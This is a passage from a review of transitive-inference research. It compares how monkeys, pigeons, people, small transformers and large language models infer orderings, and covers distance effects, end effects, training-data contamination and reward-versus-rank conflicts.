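A neural network can fail in the opposite way to the bees, by answering every premise pair correctly but performing at chance on untrained interior pairs. Geerts and colleagues found this in two-layer transformers trained on seven ranked items, A to G. Each input was a series of labelled pairs, with +1 if the first item ranked higher and −1 if it ranked lower, followed by a pair whose label the network had to supply. During training, the items in that last pair were always neighbours in the ranking.

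In the in-weights version, the earlier pairs in the input were unrelated pictures with random labels. These networks answered untrained pairs above chance at every symbolic distance. Their internal activity varied across pairs mainly along one direction, which ordered the pairs by the difference in rank between their two items.

In the in-context version, with a new ranking in every input, the networks mastered the neighbouring pairs and performed at chance on interior test pairs, but did better than chance on pairs with an end item, such as A and C. The same pattern held across ten training runs. Doing better on pairs with an end item takes no inference, because the input contains every neighbouring pair in both orders. An end item therefore appears twice and has the same result both times, while every other item wins twice and loses twice.

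A researcher who pooled all the untrained pairs could easily miss the failure. The table shows the score of a learner that always answers correctly when a pair includes an end item and guesses otherwise.

| Items in the series | Untrained pairs | Interior test pairs | Score on all untrained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 92% |
| 7 | 15 | 6 | 80% |
| 10 | 36 | 21 | 71% |
| 20 | 171 | 136 | 60% |

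Geerts and colleagues traced the failure to the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the input to later ones. In the first layer, heads at each label attended to the pair just before it, so the label's position held both the pair and its answer. In the second layer, heads at the question attended to the position that held the same pair and copied the label. This arrangement, called an induction circuit, works perfectly for B and C but has no matching pair to copy from when the question is B and D.

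Two further findings suggest that this copying produces the correct answers. Geerts and colleagues scored each second-layer head by how much more it attended to the correct position than to the incorrect ones. The scores rose sharply when the network abruptly began to answer correctly, about 12,000 steps into training. The team then found that disabling any single head made little difference, except for one that did little matching itself but that the others seemed to depend on. When they kept only that head and one other, the better the other head was at matching, the more accurate the network was.

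When Geerts and colleagues added questions about distant pairs to the training, the same in-context networks answered interior pairs above chance, although they took longer to learn. The rankings were still new each time, so the networks could not have memorised the answers and must have learned to combine the pairs.

Pretraining a network on linear regression, with no ranking questions, gave the same result. The network saw inputs x with outputs Wx, where the multiplier W changed from one sequence to the next, and had to predict the output for a new x. It then chose correctly on interior pairs without further training. It had no induction circuit, and its internal activity again arranged pairs by the gap in rank. This agrees with the learned-ranking account, in which fitting a linear rule to neighbouring pairs is enough to rank the items.

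Whether a transformer passes the B against D test in context thus depends heavily on its earlier training. Outsiders usually don't know what a commercial language model was trained on.

### Language models given an order in the prompt

Geerts and colleagues also tested large language models from the Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5 families. Each prompt compared neighbouring items in a series of 20 and then asked about two of the items. The models had to answer yes or no without writing out their reasoning. They did better when the statements agreed with real sizes than when the statements reversed them. Geerts and colleagues relate this to their small networks, which generalised more readily from rankings in their weights than from rankings in context. But a model that already knows a whale is bigger than a goldfish can answer without making an inference from either the prompt or its training.

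Some prompts included an instruction to imagine the items on a number line, and others on a circle. The number line worked better for every model except the smallest, especially when the statements contradicted real sizes. So the way a question describes the items affects whether a model answers transitively. A prompt that mentions a number line also supplies the structure the test is supposed to detect.

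Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, came closer to the animal procedure. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, two of seven neutral words at a time and told it only whether its choice was correct. Each of the six neighbouring pairs had ten trials. The model learned each pair within three to five trials but then scored 40% on untrained interior pairs, roughly chance.

The same model did far better when the prompt stated the relations. *Position* reports 97% accuracy across all pairs for animals in their true order of size, 92% for random strings of characters and 78% for animals in reverse order. GPT-4o could evidently use a stated order that it did not infer from feedback. These quick answers may understate what models can do, since *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* finds that language models are more accurate on invented relations when they reason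 step by step before responding.

### Comparisons the model may already have met

The main obstacle to using the five-item test on values is that nobody can certify that a given comparison was absent from a large language model's training text. Utility elicitation uses held-out pairs in a weaker sense. Researchers leave these pairs out when fitting the scores, but the pairs may still have appeared in the model's training text.

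Suppose a model's training text contained all ten comparisons among five outcomes, and the writers broadly agreed on their order. A model that had memorised the ten answers separately would look perfectly consistent. Scores fitted to nine of the answers could predict the tenth, although the model had inferred none of them from the others. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data helps explain why the scores of larger models resemble one another, which would mean that part of the ordering was already in the text.

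Many of the comparisons are surely literally new, since few people can have weighed a pet parrot against property rights for AIs. But a model might have absorbed a favourable view of parrots from some documents and an unfavourable view of AI ownership from others, and chosen on the basis of those two views. It would then have a real ranking of outcomes, built up one outcome at a time. Memorisation is a greater worry for familiar conflicts, such as honesty against money, which people have written about many times. The source of the answers hardly matters for predicting choices in familiar conflicts, but it does matter when a developer needs to predict what the model will choose in a conflict that nobody has described.

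Searching the training text can miss items that share the substance of a test question but not its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such items in the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They searched all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the rest, and found at least one match for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) likewise lists 36 benchmark examples that only a search tolerant of rewording flagged.

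Even a perfect search for paraphrases would miss some training data that helps a model answer a test question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can lead a model to an answer even after developers have removed the question. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half. Training on text that was only similar in topic barely changed the scores.

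These studies concern questions with correct answers. Relevant text about values would be harder to find, since a novel about an honest shopkeeper who goes bankrupt implies a view on honesty and money without explicitly comparing them.

### Invented items and controlled fine-tuning

Researchers can test a language model on invented items, such as random strings, that its training text doesn't rank. They can also shuffle the items across the ranks between runs, as Giurfa and colleagues did with odours, so that any accidental associations cancel out. But the training text probably includes many puzzles about who is taller than whom, so the kind of problem may still be familiar. Success with invented items may therefore reflect the same sort of practice as in Geerts and colleagues' networks, which learned to answer transitively by training on distant pairs.

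The greater drawback is that invented items have no value to the model before the experiment. A test with random strings can show how a model forms an order from what it is told, but not whether the model's existing preferences form one.

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control when the items are real. They can train a model on chosen neighbouring pairs and keep the other pairs out of the new training data. Earlier exposure remains, but comparing copies of the model can separate its effect from that of the new training. Spiesberger and colleagues did something similar with models whose original training data are not public. They started their clean and contaminated runs from the same model, so that any earlier exposure would affect both.

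One copy of a model could be fine-tuned on neighbouring pairs ordered from A down to E, and another copy on the reverse order. Suppose the first then chooses B over D 90% of the time and the second 40%. The 50-point difference comes from the fine-tuning. The average of 65%, rather than 50%, suggests that the model already leaned towards B before fine-tuning. Cheng and Lippl's true and reversed poker orders allow the same kind of comparison.

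Fine-tuning changes the preferences that the researcher wanted to measure. If a model learns to put honesty above speed and speed above thrift, and then puts honesty above thrift, the result shows how it extends newly trained priorities. That result is useful to a developer who trains priorities into a model in the same way, but it does not show whether the model had ranked the three before fine-tuning.

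## What distance effects and end effects show

A learner's errors and response times across all the pairs are more informative than its choice between B and D. But the ordinary distance effect, in which learners do better on pairs that are farther apart in the order, can't distinguish between three of the four accounts. The effect occurs whenever each item has one number and the comparison is noisy, whether that number is a position, a strength built from reward, or a by-product of training. Geerts and colleagues, for example, found it in their in-weights transformers.

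The distance effect counts against the pair-linking account, at least when the learner recalls one pair after another, because every extra link is another chance to fail. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Jacob Russin, Joonhwa Kim and colleagues at Brown University write that they know of no nonhuman animal that has shown the reversed effect. That makes step-by-step linking an unlikely explanation of most animal results. Models such as REMERGE, in which the pair memories act together, are harder to rule out.

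### Why end effects show less

An end effect is consistent with all four accounts. A learner with no representation of order can also show one, since it only has to memorise which item always wins and which always loses.

End effects appear even when the test requires no inference. Rane and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts that stated all the neighbouring pairs in a list and then asked about those same pairs. The model made few errors, mostly on pairs near the middle of the list.

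Even a single end item can create a false distance effect. In a seven-item series from A to G, G appears in one of the six neighbouring pairs, one of the five pairs at distance 2, and the only pair at distance 6. A learner that knew only to avoid G, and guessed on every other pair, would therefore score 58% at distance 1, 60% at distance 2, and 63%, 67%, 75% and 100% at distances 3 to 6.

### Opposite effects in the same people

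Russin and colleagues argue that people sometimes compare positions in a stored order and sometimes link the premises, depending on what they already know. They call the first strategy geometric and the second algebraic.

In their version of linking, the learner starts from one of the two items and follows the premises in a random direction. It can work out the order by reaching the other item, or by reaching the end of the series first, which means the other item lies in the opposite direction. The learner is allowed between one and five steps, and guesses if it runs out. The table gives the resulting accuracy for a nine-item series whose end items never appear in a question. The figures for stored positions assume comparison noise with a standard deviation of three ranks.

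| Symbolic distance | Comparing stored positions | Linking premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% |
| 4 | 91% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 78% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

A learner that links premises loses the most accuracy between distances 1 and 2, because distance 2 is the first that requires combining premises. Accuracy falls more slowly after that because items that are far apart lie near the ends of the order, so a search that starts in the wrong direction soon reaches an end.

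In the first experiment, 40 people learned which pictured objects some aliens preferred. They had 100 trials on neighbouring pairs from one series of seven pictures, usually with a row of clues on the screen. They then took two tests without feedback. One used the familiar pictures with the clues covered by grey boxes, so people had to rely on memory. The other used new pictures and showed all the clues needed to work out the answer.

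As distance increased from 1 to 6, a typical participant's fitted accuracy rose from 74% to 92% on the familiar series of pictures and fell from 94% to 70% on a new one. Response times on new series rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair. On the familiar series they stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds, with no clear relation to distance.

Response time was a more consistent sign of linking in individuals than accuracy. It rose with distance on the new series for 39 of the 40 people, whereas only 22 showed both predicted trends in accuracy. Individual accuracy trends are noisy because each person had only 40 trials per test, but some people may also have used other methods. A group average can hide such differences, which pigeons also seem to show. Drake University's laboratory page *relational learning* reports that damage to the hippocampus impaired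 only those pigeons that weren't relying on reward values.

The rise in accuracy on familiar pictures is weaker evidence than the rise in response time on new ones. People did well on every pair containing the lowest picture, G, but not on every pair containing A, so some of the rise in accuracy could come from a habit of avoiding G. People also did better on trained neighbours than on pairs at distance 2, which suggests that they remembered some specific pairs.

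The training trials show how people may move from one strategy to the other. Some trials had extra pictures between the two in question, so anyone relying on the clues had to combine more of them. Accuracy fell as the number of extra pictures grew in the first 50 trials but hardly varied with that number in the last 50, as expected if people had begun to answer from memory.

### The same test in language models

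Russin and colleagues then tested 22 language models with downloadable weights and one to 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained no comparisons for familiar orders, such as countries by population and animals by weight. The new orders ranked common first names by height or invented cities by population, and the prompt stated all ten neighbouring pairs in scrambled order. Each model had to answer immediately whether a comparison was true or false.

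Of the 18 models accurate enough on the familiar orders to be included, 15 showed the ordinary distance effect on those orders and the reversed effect on the new ones. In a simpler count of all 22 models, 15 were less accurate at distance 6 than at distance 1 on the new orders.

The team pretested the familiar items on one of the models, Qwen3-32B, and spaced them so that neighbours would be nearly impossible to tell apart and the most distant items would be nearly certain to be told apart. This built a distance effect into the materials, at least for that model. The models may also have read the population figures directly, so the familiar test doesn't show that they inferred an order from neighbouring pairs.

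The reversed effect in immediate answers doesn't require linking either. A model could copy the answer when the prompt states the pair and guess otherwise, as Geerts and colleagues' in-context networks did on interior pairs. It would then score 100% at distance 1 and 50% at every greater distance. A straight line fitted to those scores would fall by about seven percentage points per rank, even though the model never links two premises. A better test for linking would start at distance 2, because the model can copy the answers at distance 1.

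The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence. Russin and colleagues let each model reason for up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), then cut the text off at various lengths and asked for an answer. For 18 of 19 models, new orders required more reasoning than familiar ones, and the amount required grew with distance. The team also counted the inferences in two models' reasoning. A question at distance 4, for example, takes three inferences to join four premises. By 512 tokens, both models had made at least 90% of the inferences needed at every distance, so they were evidently linking premises in writing.

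Small transformers trained from scratch showed the same two effects, but their training had included worked examples of linking. Reasoning length grew with distance for three of the four formats used to write those examples. In the fourth, the network stated how its starting item compared with each item it reached, and distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than near ones. Reasoning length therefore does not always grow with distance, even in a network that reasons step by step.

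The strategy the small networks learned depended on how varied their training was. Networks trained mostly on one or a few orders memorised them, while networks trained on many conflicting orders of the same items learned to infer the order from the context. At intermediate levels of variety, some networks did both well. Rane and colleagues describe a similar shift in pigeons learning to match pictures. The birds memorised individual answers with 24 pictures but used a general rule with larger sets of up to 768.

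### When the premises contradict what the learner knows

The order people are told can conflict with the order they already know. In their second experiment, Russin and colleagues showed 99 people eight statements about the weights of nine animals and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. For 49 people, the statements matched the real order. For the other 50, the statements described a shuffled order, so some were false.

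With true statements, accuracy rose with distance and the median response time was 1.9 seconds, too short for most people to have read eight sentences. With the shuffled order, accuracy fell with distance and the median time was 10.3 seconds. When two animals were at least two ranks apart in the shuffled order, people answered 83% to 87% of questions correctly if the answer was true of real animals, and 56% to 61% if it was false. Most of the drop in accuracy came between distances 1 and 2, but response times kept rising with distance, which is harder to explain by copying and guessing.

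The language models showed a similar conflict, even though they were instructed to use only the comparisons in the prompt. When they answered immediately, they did better with a true order than with a reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. More reasoning improved accuracy on reversed orders in 98 of the 110, but it didn't always remove the influence of prior knowledge. In one failed attempt, Qwen2.5-32B joined two chains with the claim that Texas has more people than Kansas, which is true but contradicted the order in the prompt.

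The same conflict could arise when a user gives a model a list of priorities that differs from the one it learned in training. If these results carry over to values, the model's quick answers would be most likely to be wrong on pairs that the list doesn't compare directly. The model would also need more reasoning to compare priorities that are further apart on the list, and ranking the last priority above the first might do the most harm.

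### Disabling one strategy at a time

Distance effects show only that behaviour fits a strategy, so Russin and colleagues interfered with the networks themselves. To disable the stored order, they found the direction in a network's internal activity that best tracked the familiar ranks and removed each item's position along it at every layer. To disable linking, they found the attention heads that focused most on the relevant premises during reasoning and replaced those heads' output with an average.

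| Network and intervention | Familiar orders, answered at once | Orders in the prompt, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, rank direction erased | Much worse | Largely unchanged |
| Small transformers, two context-reading heads disabled | Unchanged | Much worse |
| Qwen3-32B, rank direction erased | Worse | Not impaired |
| Qwen3-32B, 32 context-reading heads disabled | Little change | Worse |

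Each intervention harmed one ability and spared the other, so the two abilities depend on largely separate parts of the network. If erasing the rank direction had damaged the network as a whole, reasoning should have suffered too. Erasing a random direction in Qwen3-32B, or disabling 32 random heads, had little effect.

Erasing the rank direction in the small transformers also removed their bias towards the familiar order when the prompt reversed it. In Qwen3-32B, erasing it largely removed the distance effect on familiar items. This is good evidence that the effect came from stored rank information. It doesn't distinguish between the ordering, item-value and learned-ranking accounts, since items could lie along such a direction under all three. Russin and colleagues accept that simple associations could produce their geometric strategy.

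Changing the direction worked less well than erasing it. Flipping it pushed the small transformers' choices below chance, as if the order were reversed, but did not push Qwen3-32B's below chance. Writing a random new order along the direction shifted the small transformers' immediate answers towards that order but barely moved Qwen's. Qwen evidently uses the direction, but changing it doesn't give a researcher full control over the model's ranking.

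The strategies may also compete during learning. The team disabled the context-reading heads in ten small networks while they learned a fixed order with reasoning. The networks became worse at new orders but better at untrained pairs from the fixed one. This resembles the benefit people gained from midazolam, perhaps because a learner that can look up an answer has less need to store it. The comparison is less clean than the one in the table, because disabling random heads harmed reasoning about as much and also improved interior pairs, though by less.

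### The ordinary effect in GPT-4o

*Position* reports the opposite result for orders given in a prompt. Rane and colleagues argue that tests of language models should adopt practices from animal research, such as controlling for simpler explanations, varying the stimuli and studying the kinds of errors a subject makes. They cite chimpanzees that learned to match a picture to a sample more than 90% of the time. Control tests showed that the chimpanzees had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose.

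Rane and colleagues gave GPT-4o the order of each neighbouring pair in a seven-item sequence and asked it to judge every possible pair. The items were animals in order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings. In all three cases, accuracy rose with the distance between items in the sequence, whether the prompt used "bigger" or the symbol ">". Prior knowledge could explain this for the true size order, but not for the reverse order or the random strings.

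The end items could explain much of the disagreement, since Rane and colleagues asked about them. Russin and colleagues had noticed that some models did better near the ends, so they used eleven items and asked only about the middle seven.

The table shows how a learner that does no linking or ordering would perform on the two tasks. This learner copies the pairs in the prompt, recognises the end items, and guesses otherwise.

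| Symbolic distance | Seven items, all pairs tested | Eleven items, middle seven tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% |

On pairs that the prompt doesn't state, this learner shows an ordinary distance effect in the first task and none in the second. Including the second task's stated pairs in the analysis produces a reversed distance effect overall.

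The two teams treated the stated pairs differently. Rane and colleagues measured accuracy relative to the stated pairs. GPT-4o answered those pairs best, so the rise they report must come from the pairs it had to infer. Russin and colleagues included the stated pairs when they fitted a line to each model's accuracy. A model might score 100% at distance 1, 70% at distance 2 and two points more at each further distance. It would show an ordinary effect by the first method and a reversed one by the second.

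GPT-4o did more than copy and spot ends, though. The learner in the table would average 86% over the 21 pairs of a seven-item series, and GPT-4o averaged 92% with random strings, so it must have done better than chance on interior test pairs. It may have assembled the order as it read the prompt, as some of Geerts and colleagues' small networks could after suitable training. GPT-4o was also not among the 22 models that Russin and colleagues tested, and results from a single model can't show whether the ordinary effect is typical. The two studies don't show how GPT-4o would do on interior pairs from a longer series.

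### Answer scores when accuracy is perfect

A distance effect in accuracy disappears when a learner gets everything right. It also disappears when the learner guesses throughout, as GPT-4o did on untrained pairs when it had to learn an order from feedback. Animal researchers can use response times instead, but the time a language model takes depends on the computer and on how much text it writes.

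One substitute is the gap between answer scores. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, and a higher score makes the token more likely. The gap, or logit margin, is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. If m is the margin and the model has only two answers to choose from, the probability of the correct one is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

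A margin of 5 gives 99.3% accuracy and a margin of 10 gives 99.995%. Those accuracies would be hard to tell apart in a few hundred trials, even though one margin is twice the other. In Singh's small transformers, the margin kept growing with distance after accuracy had reached its ceiling.

The margin can also reflect a preference for a particular answer. Suppose a model leans towards "true" by 2 units, and its knowledge of a pair adds 3 units in favour of the correct answer. The margin is 5 when the correct answer is "true" and 1 when it is "false". Asking every question in both forms and averaging the margins recovers the 3.

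Familiar wording is harder to remove. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3, an early language model, was more confident about animals and numbers that were further apart in size. The study used animal names that were about equally common, since common names might raise confidence by themselves. The effect was reversed for months of the year, where GPT-3 was most confident about consecutive months. Text often mentions consecutive months together, which could explain GPT-3's confidence even if it had no need to link them. A reversed effect in the margin is therefore weak evidence for linking when the items have a well-known sequence.

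The margin is least useful after a model has reasoned in writing. If the reasoning ends with the statement that B ranks above D, the margin can be very wide however many steps came before. The ordering, item-value and learned-ranking accounts also all predict wider margins at greater distances, so even a more sensitive measure of the distance effect can't separate them.

### Reasoning length in place of response time

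The number of tokens in a model's reasoning is a closer substitute for response time. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family with people on six kinds of reasoning task. One of the tasks was transitive inference, with 84 problems that 310 people had solved. Within every task, the models tended to use more tokens on the problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91.

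*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that the match doesn't generally hold on tasks with invented words. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which examines content moderation dilemmas, cautions that a correlation doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way. This caution is especially relevant to value choices, where a model might write more because a question is controversial, regardless of the distance between the options.

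On unfamiliar problems, the length of a model's reasoning can stop tracking difficulty. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search method, so they knew how many steps each maze required. On mazes like those in training, the length of the reasoning roughly followed the number of steps. On open grids with no walls, the easiest problems, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes wrote until it hit its limit of about 32,000 tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 between length and difficulty on another unfamiliar kind of maze. A long answer about an unusual pair of options may therefore show only that the pair is unusual.

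Mistakes can create a false distance effect too. *SCoRE* (2025) found that at the same level of difficulty, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote less when right than when wrong. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens for a correct answer and 900 for a wrong one, whatever the distance. If it is right 95% of the time on near pairs and 75% on far ones, its average answer length rises from 330 to 450 tokens. Researchers should analyze correct answers separately, much as Russin and colleagues did with people's response times.

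*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that people also took longer on longer items (a correlation of 0.67), so it removed the effect of prompt length before comparing people with models. Adjusting a model's effort setting is no substitute for this control. Hu and Wang found that the setting acted mainly as an upper limit and hardly changed how much the models wrote about most problems.

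Total length also includes text other than inferences. In one correct answer of 693 tokens, Qwen3-32B copied out all ten premises, built the chain, and then checked every link again. Cutting the reasoning short avoids counting the final checks but still counts the copying. Counting the inferences is more direct, but the answer may not depend on them. In one failure, Qwen reached the right conclusion in its reasoning and then gave the wrong answer.

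## What happens when reward and rank are made to conflict

After ordinary training, a learner that has stored the order of the items usually makes the same choices as one that has learned a reward-based strength for each item. Experimenters can distinguish the two by changing the size or frequency of an item's reward without changing its rank.

### Paying more for lower-ranked items

In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen and colleagues gave four macaques lists of seven photographs, ranked A to G. Only choosing the higher-ranked photograph in a pair earned water. Under the reversed schedule, a correct choice of A earned one drop, B two, and so on up to six for F. Under the matching schedule, A earned six drops and F one. Each monkey learned six lists under each schedule.

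The table shows what each item would earn per choice, on average, if a learner picked at random in every pair.

| Item | Reversed: drops when correct | Average, neighbouring pairs | Average, all pairs | Matching: drops when correct | Average, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5 | 4.2 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| D | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
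| E | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| F | 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| G | never correct | 0 | 0 | never correct | 0 |

During training on neighbouring pairs, the average rewards under the reversed schedule run opposite to rank from B to F. A learner that compared them would get only F against G right and would have to guess on A against B. Once all 21 pairs appear, the averages rise and then fall along the order, so comparing them gives the right answer for 12 pairs, the wrong answer for six and a tie for three.

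A learner that chooses by these values also changes them. If it began choosing correctly every time, it would pick each item only when that item was rewarded, so the value of A would settle at one drop and the value of F at six. The learner would then prefer F to every item ranked above it, and its accuracy would collapse. Under the matching schedule, the same process gives values from six drops for A down to one for F, which support correct choices.

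Jensen and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each item's reward. One version, fitted to the monkeys' choices, followed its values loosely and did slightly better than chance, because choices that went against its values were often correct. Another, tuned to earn as much water as possible, followed its values closely. It was nearly perfect under the matching schedule and slightly below chance in testing under the reversed one. No setting in between got more than 60% correct on the reversed schedule, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs.

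The monkeys did better than either version. Under both schedules, their accuracy was above chance by the end of training and remained so when all the pairs appeared. Under the reversed schedule, though, they learned more slowly and were less accurate in testing.

### Working back from errors to positions

Jensen and colleagues then used the monkeys' errors to estimate where each item lay on an internal scale. Their model adds random choices to the positional equation for noisy comparisons:

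P(A over B) = q/2 + (1 − q) × Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ),

where μ is an item's average position, σ its uncertainty, and q the share of trials on which the monkey picks at random. If q is 0.1 and the scaled gap is 1, accuracy is 81%, compared with 84% if the monkey never picks at random. The team looked for the seven positions, seven uncertainties and single value of q that best reproduced the accuracy on each pair.

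In the first training sessions, the estimated positions resembled the average rewards. Evenly spaced positions fitted better from the second session under the matching schedule, and from the third under the reversed one, through the end of testing. The estimated order was correct under the matching schedule and approximately correct under the reversed one, where A was out of place. The estimates from testing are more trustworthy than those from training because they draw on 21 pairs rather than six. Six pairs are too few to determine 15 quantities without relying heavily on the model's assumptions.

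Reward size still distorted the pattern of accuracy across pairs under the reversed schedule, but in almost every test session its estimated effect was smaller than that of symbolic distance. Jensen and colleagues conclude that two systems work in parallel, one driven by reward and one by a model of the list.

The evidence for inference on new pairs is weaker than the overall accuracy suggests. When each untrained interior pair first appeared under the reversed schedule, the monkeys chose close to chance. Their initial accuracy, estimated backwards from the rest of the session with a statistical model, was somewhat above chance, with wide uncertainty. Correct choices continued to earn water during testing, so they could also have learned the new pairs one by one. The distance effect under both schedules makes pure memorisation unlikely, but it doesn't show how much the monkeys knew before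 the test began.

### When monkeys follow the larger reward

Monkeys tested without food followed reward size much more. *Evolution of social cognition and the cognitive bases of transitive inference* (Paxton, 2012) reports four experiments with 12 rhesus macaques. Regina Paxton Gazes, N. W. Chee and Robert Hampton also published the experiments as a journal article that year. In the first experiment, the monkeys learned seven-item lists with equal rewards and chose correctly on 72% of untrained interior pairs. Their accuracy rose with the distance between the two items in the list.

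The second experiment measured how strongly the monkeys associated each list item with reward. Two pictures appeared side by side on a touchscreen, and touching either one occasionally earned food. Sometimes a list item replaced the left-hand picture for 30 seconds, and touches earned nothing during that time. The item's value was measured as the share of touches it received.

The method worked on a simpler task, where the measured values tracked the monkeys' choices between rewarded and unrewarded pictures. But differences in value did not predict choices on the 15 untrained pairs of list items. In six of those pairs, the lower-ranked item had the higher measured value, but the monkeys often chose the higher-ranked one. Symbolic distance correlated more strongly with choices, but the correlation of 0.51 fell just short of statistical significance.

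In the third experiment, Paxton made the rewards unequal. When rank and reward agreed, A, B and C each earned two food pellets, and D, E and F each earned one. These amounts were reversed when rank and reward conflicted. The monkeys learned the neighbouring pairs to the same standard in both conditions, but made more errors on AB, BC and CD when rank and reward conflicted.

| Untrained pairs | Correct when rank and reward agreed | Correct when they conflicted |
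|---|---|---|
| Unequal rewards: BD, BE, BF, CE, CF | 90% | 37% |
| Equal rewards: AC, DF | 90% | 76% |

The monkeys usually chose the lower-ranked item when it had brought twice the reward. On the two equally rewarded pairs, AC and DF, they were right 76% of the time. Paxton takes this to mean that they still knew the order but that the difference in reward masked this knowledge. That's possible, but A was always correct in training, so they could have chosen it over C without knowing the order. If they chose A every time, they must have got DF right only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

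The two laboratories' results conflict less than they appear to. In both experiments, choosing D earned twice as much reward as choosing B, and the monkeys did not reliably choose by rank when the conflicting pairs were new. Paxton's monkeys heard only a sound on test trials, so they couldn't correct their preference for the larger reward, while Jensen's monkeys received water as feedback. Reward size therefore seems to strongly influence a first choice, but further feedback can overcome that influence.

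### Rewarding one item heavily in advance

Experimenters can also create a conflict by rewarding a low-ranked item many times before the rest of the list appears. In the massed-training study, Jensen and colleagues began each session with 40 trials of F against G. The next 300 trials covered all the neighbouring pairs and every other pair with F or G in it, and the last 420 covered all 21 pairs. Three macaques each completed 20 to 76 sessions, with new pictures each time, and 33 students did a version half as long.

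By the end of the first block, the monkeys were choosing F about 90% of the time. When F first appeared beside a new item, they chose it less than half the time, even though every reward so far had come from choosing F. The students chose F about 80% of the time on its first appearance with a new item, but had reversed this preference by the fourth.

A strength built from rewards for F can't explain the monkeys' first choices. Those choices also don't show that the monkeys had inferred F's place in the new list, since nothing had yet indicated it. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had learned from earlier sessions that items from the opening block rank low. A simpler version is that they had learned to prefer new pictures to familiar ones. Jensen and colleagues doubt this because the monkeys learned pairs such as BC slowly, but both pictures in those pairs were new, so a preference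 for novelty would not have helped.

The later trials are better evidence of an order. The monkeys chose correctly among A to E and showed a distance effect, with no sign that the opening block had disrupted them. Lazareva and Wasserman had already tried something similar with pigeons, giving them hundreds of extra trials of D against E. The birds still preferred B to D, although reward-based models predicted chance performance or a preference for D. In a 2012 paper, also titled *Transitive inference in pigeons*, Lazareva and Wasserman measured the strengths of B and D directly and found no correlation with the birds' choices, before or after the extra training.

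### Pigeons that solve the task differently

Lazareva, Kandray and Acerbo (2015), in *Hippocampal lesion and transitive inference*, trained pigeons so that D had a stronger reward history than B, even though B ranked higher. Four pigeons still chose B over D, while six chose D. After damage to the hippocampus, the four that chose B fell to near chance, while the preference of the other six did not change.

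The groups were small, but the effect of the damage supports the idea that they used different methods. Averaging all ten birds would have suggested a mild preference for D and hidden that some birds chose by rank. A difference in method also bears on the disputed role of the hippocampus, because damage could impair transitive choice in one animal but not in another that relies on reward.

Unreliable rewards make the task harder for pigeons. Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons*, trained seven birds on five colours. Choosing the higher colour in each pair earned a reward 80% of the time and choosing the lower earned one 20% of the time, so reward and rank agreed, though less clearly than usual. As a group, the birds chose B over D only 54% of the time in the first test and 50% in the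 second.

Most of the birds had never learned that C ranked above D. When trained on this pair alone, only two reached the required accuracy, and the other five chose C on about 6% of trials. They had just learned to avoid C when it appeared with B, and choosing D earned a reward often enough that they kept doing it. The two successful birds chose B over D more often than chance in the first test, but lost this preference after extra training on C against D.

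In *Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference* (2023), the same team used reinforcement probabilities of 70% and 30%. The five birds they analysed chose B over D 64% of the time in one test and 70% in another, but with so few birds, neither figure was reliably different from chance. Only one bird learned to choose C over D, and it was the only one that showed transitive inference. The title overstates the result, since failure on an untrained pair is weak evidence about inference when the animal has not learned the premises.

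Simple reward counts have trouble explaining the experiments' results. In the 80% and 20% study, every bird had a higher ratio of correct to incorrect choices for B than for D before the first test, but most showed no clear preference for B. Camarena and colleagues conclude that neither reward strengths nor an ordering alone explains their results. They also cite a study in which three monkeys ordered items under probabilistic rewards, though Q-learning could partly explain that study's results.

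### Whether richer reward models escape

Supporters of the item-value account have more capable models than Q-learning with one value per item. Lazareva, Paxton Gazes and colleagues (2020) tested two of them in *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys*, with data from Paxton's 12 monkeys on only the lists with equal rewards. The better model, like Wynne's final model, combines item strengths with configural values for the trained pairs. They fitted it to each monkey's actual sequence of training trials, then used it to predict choices on untrained pairs.

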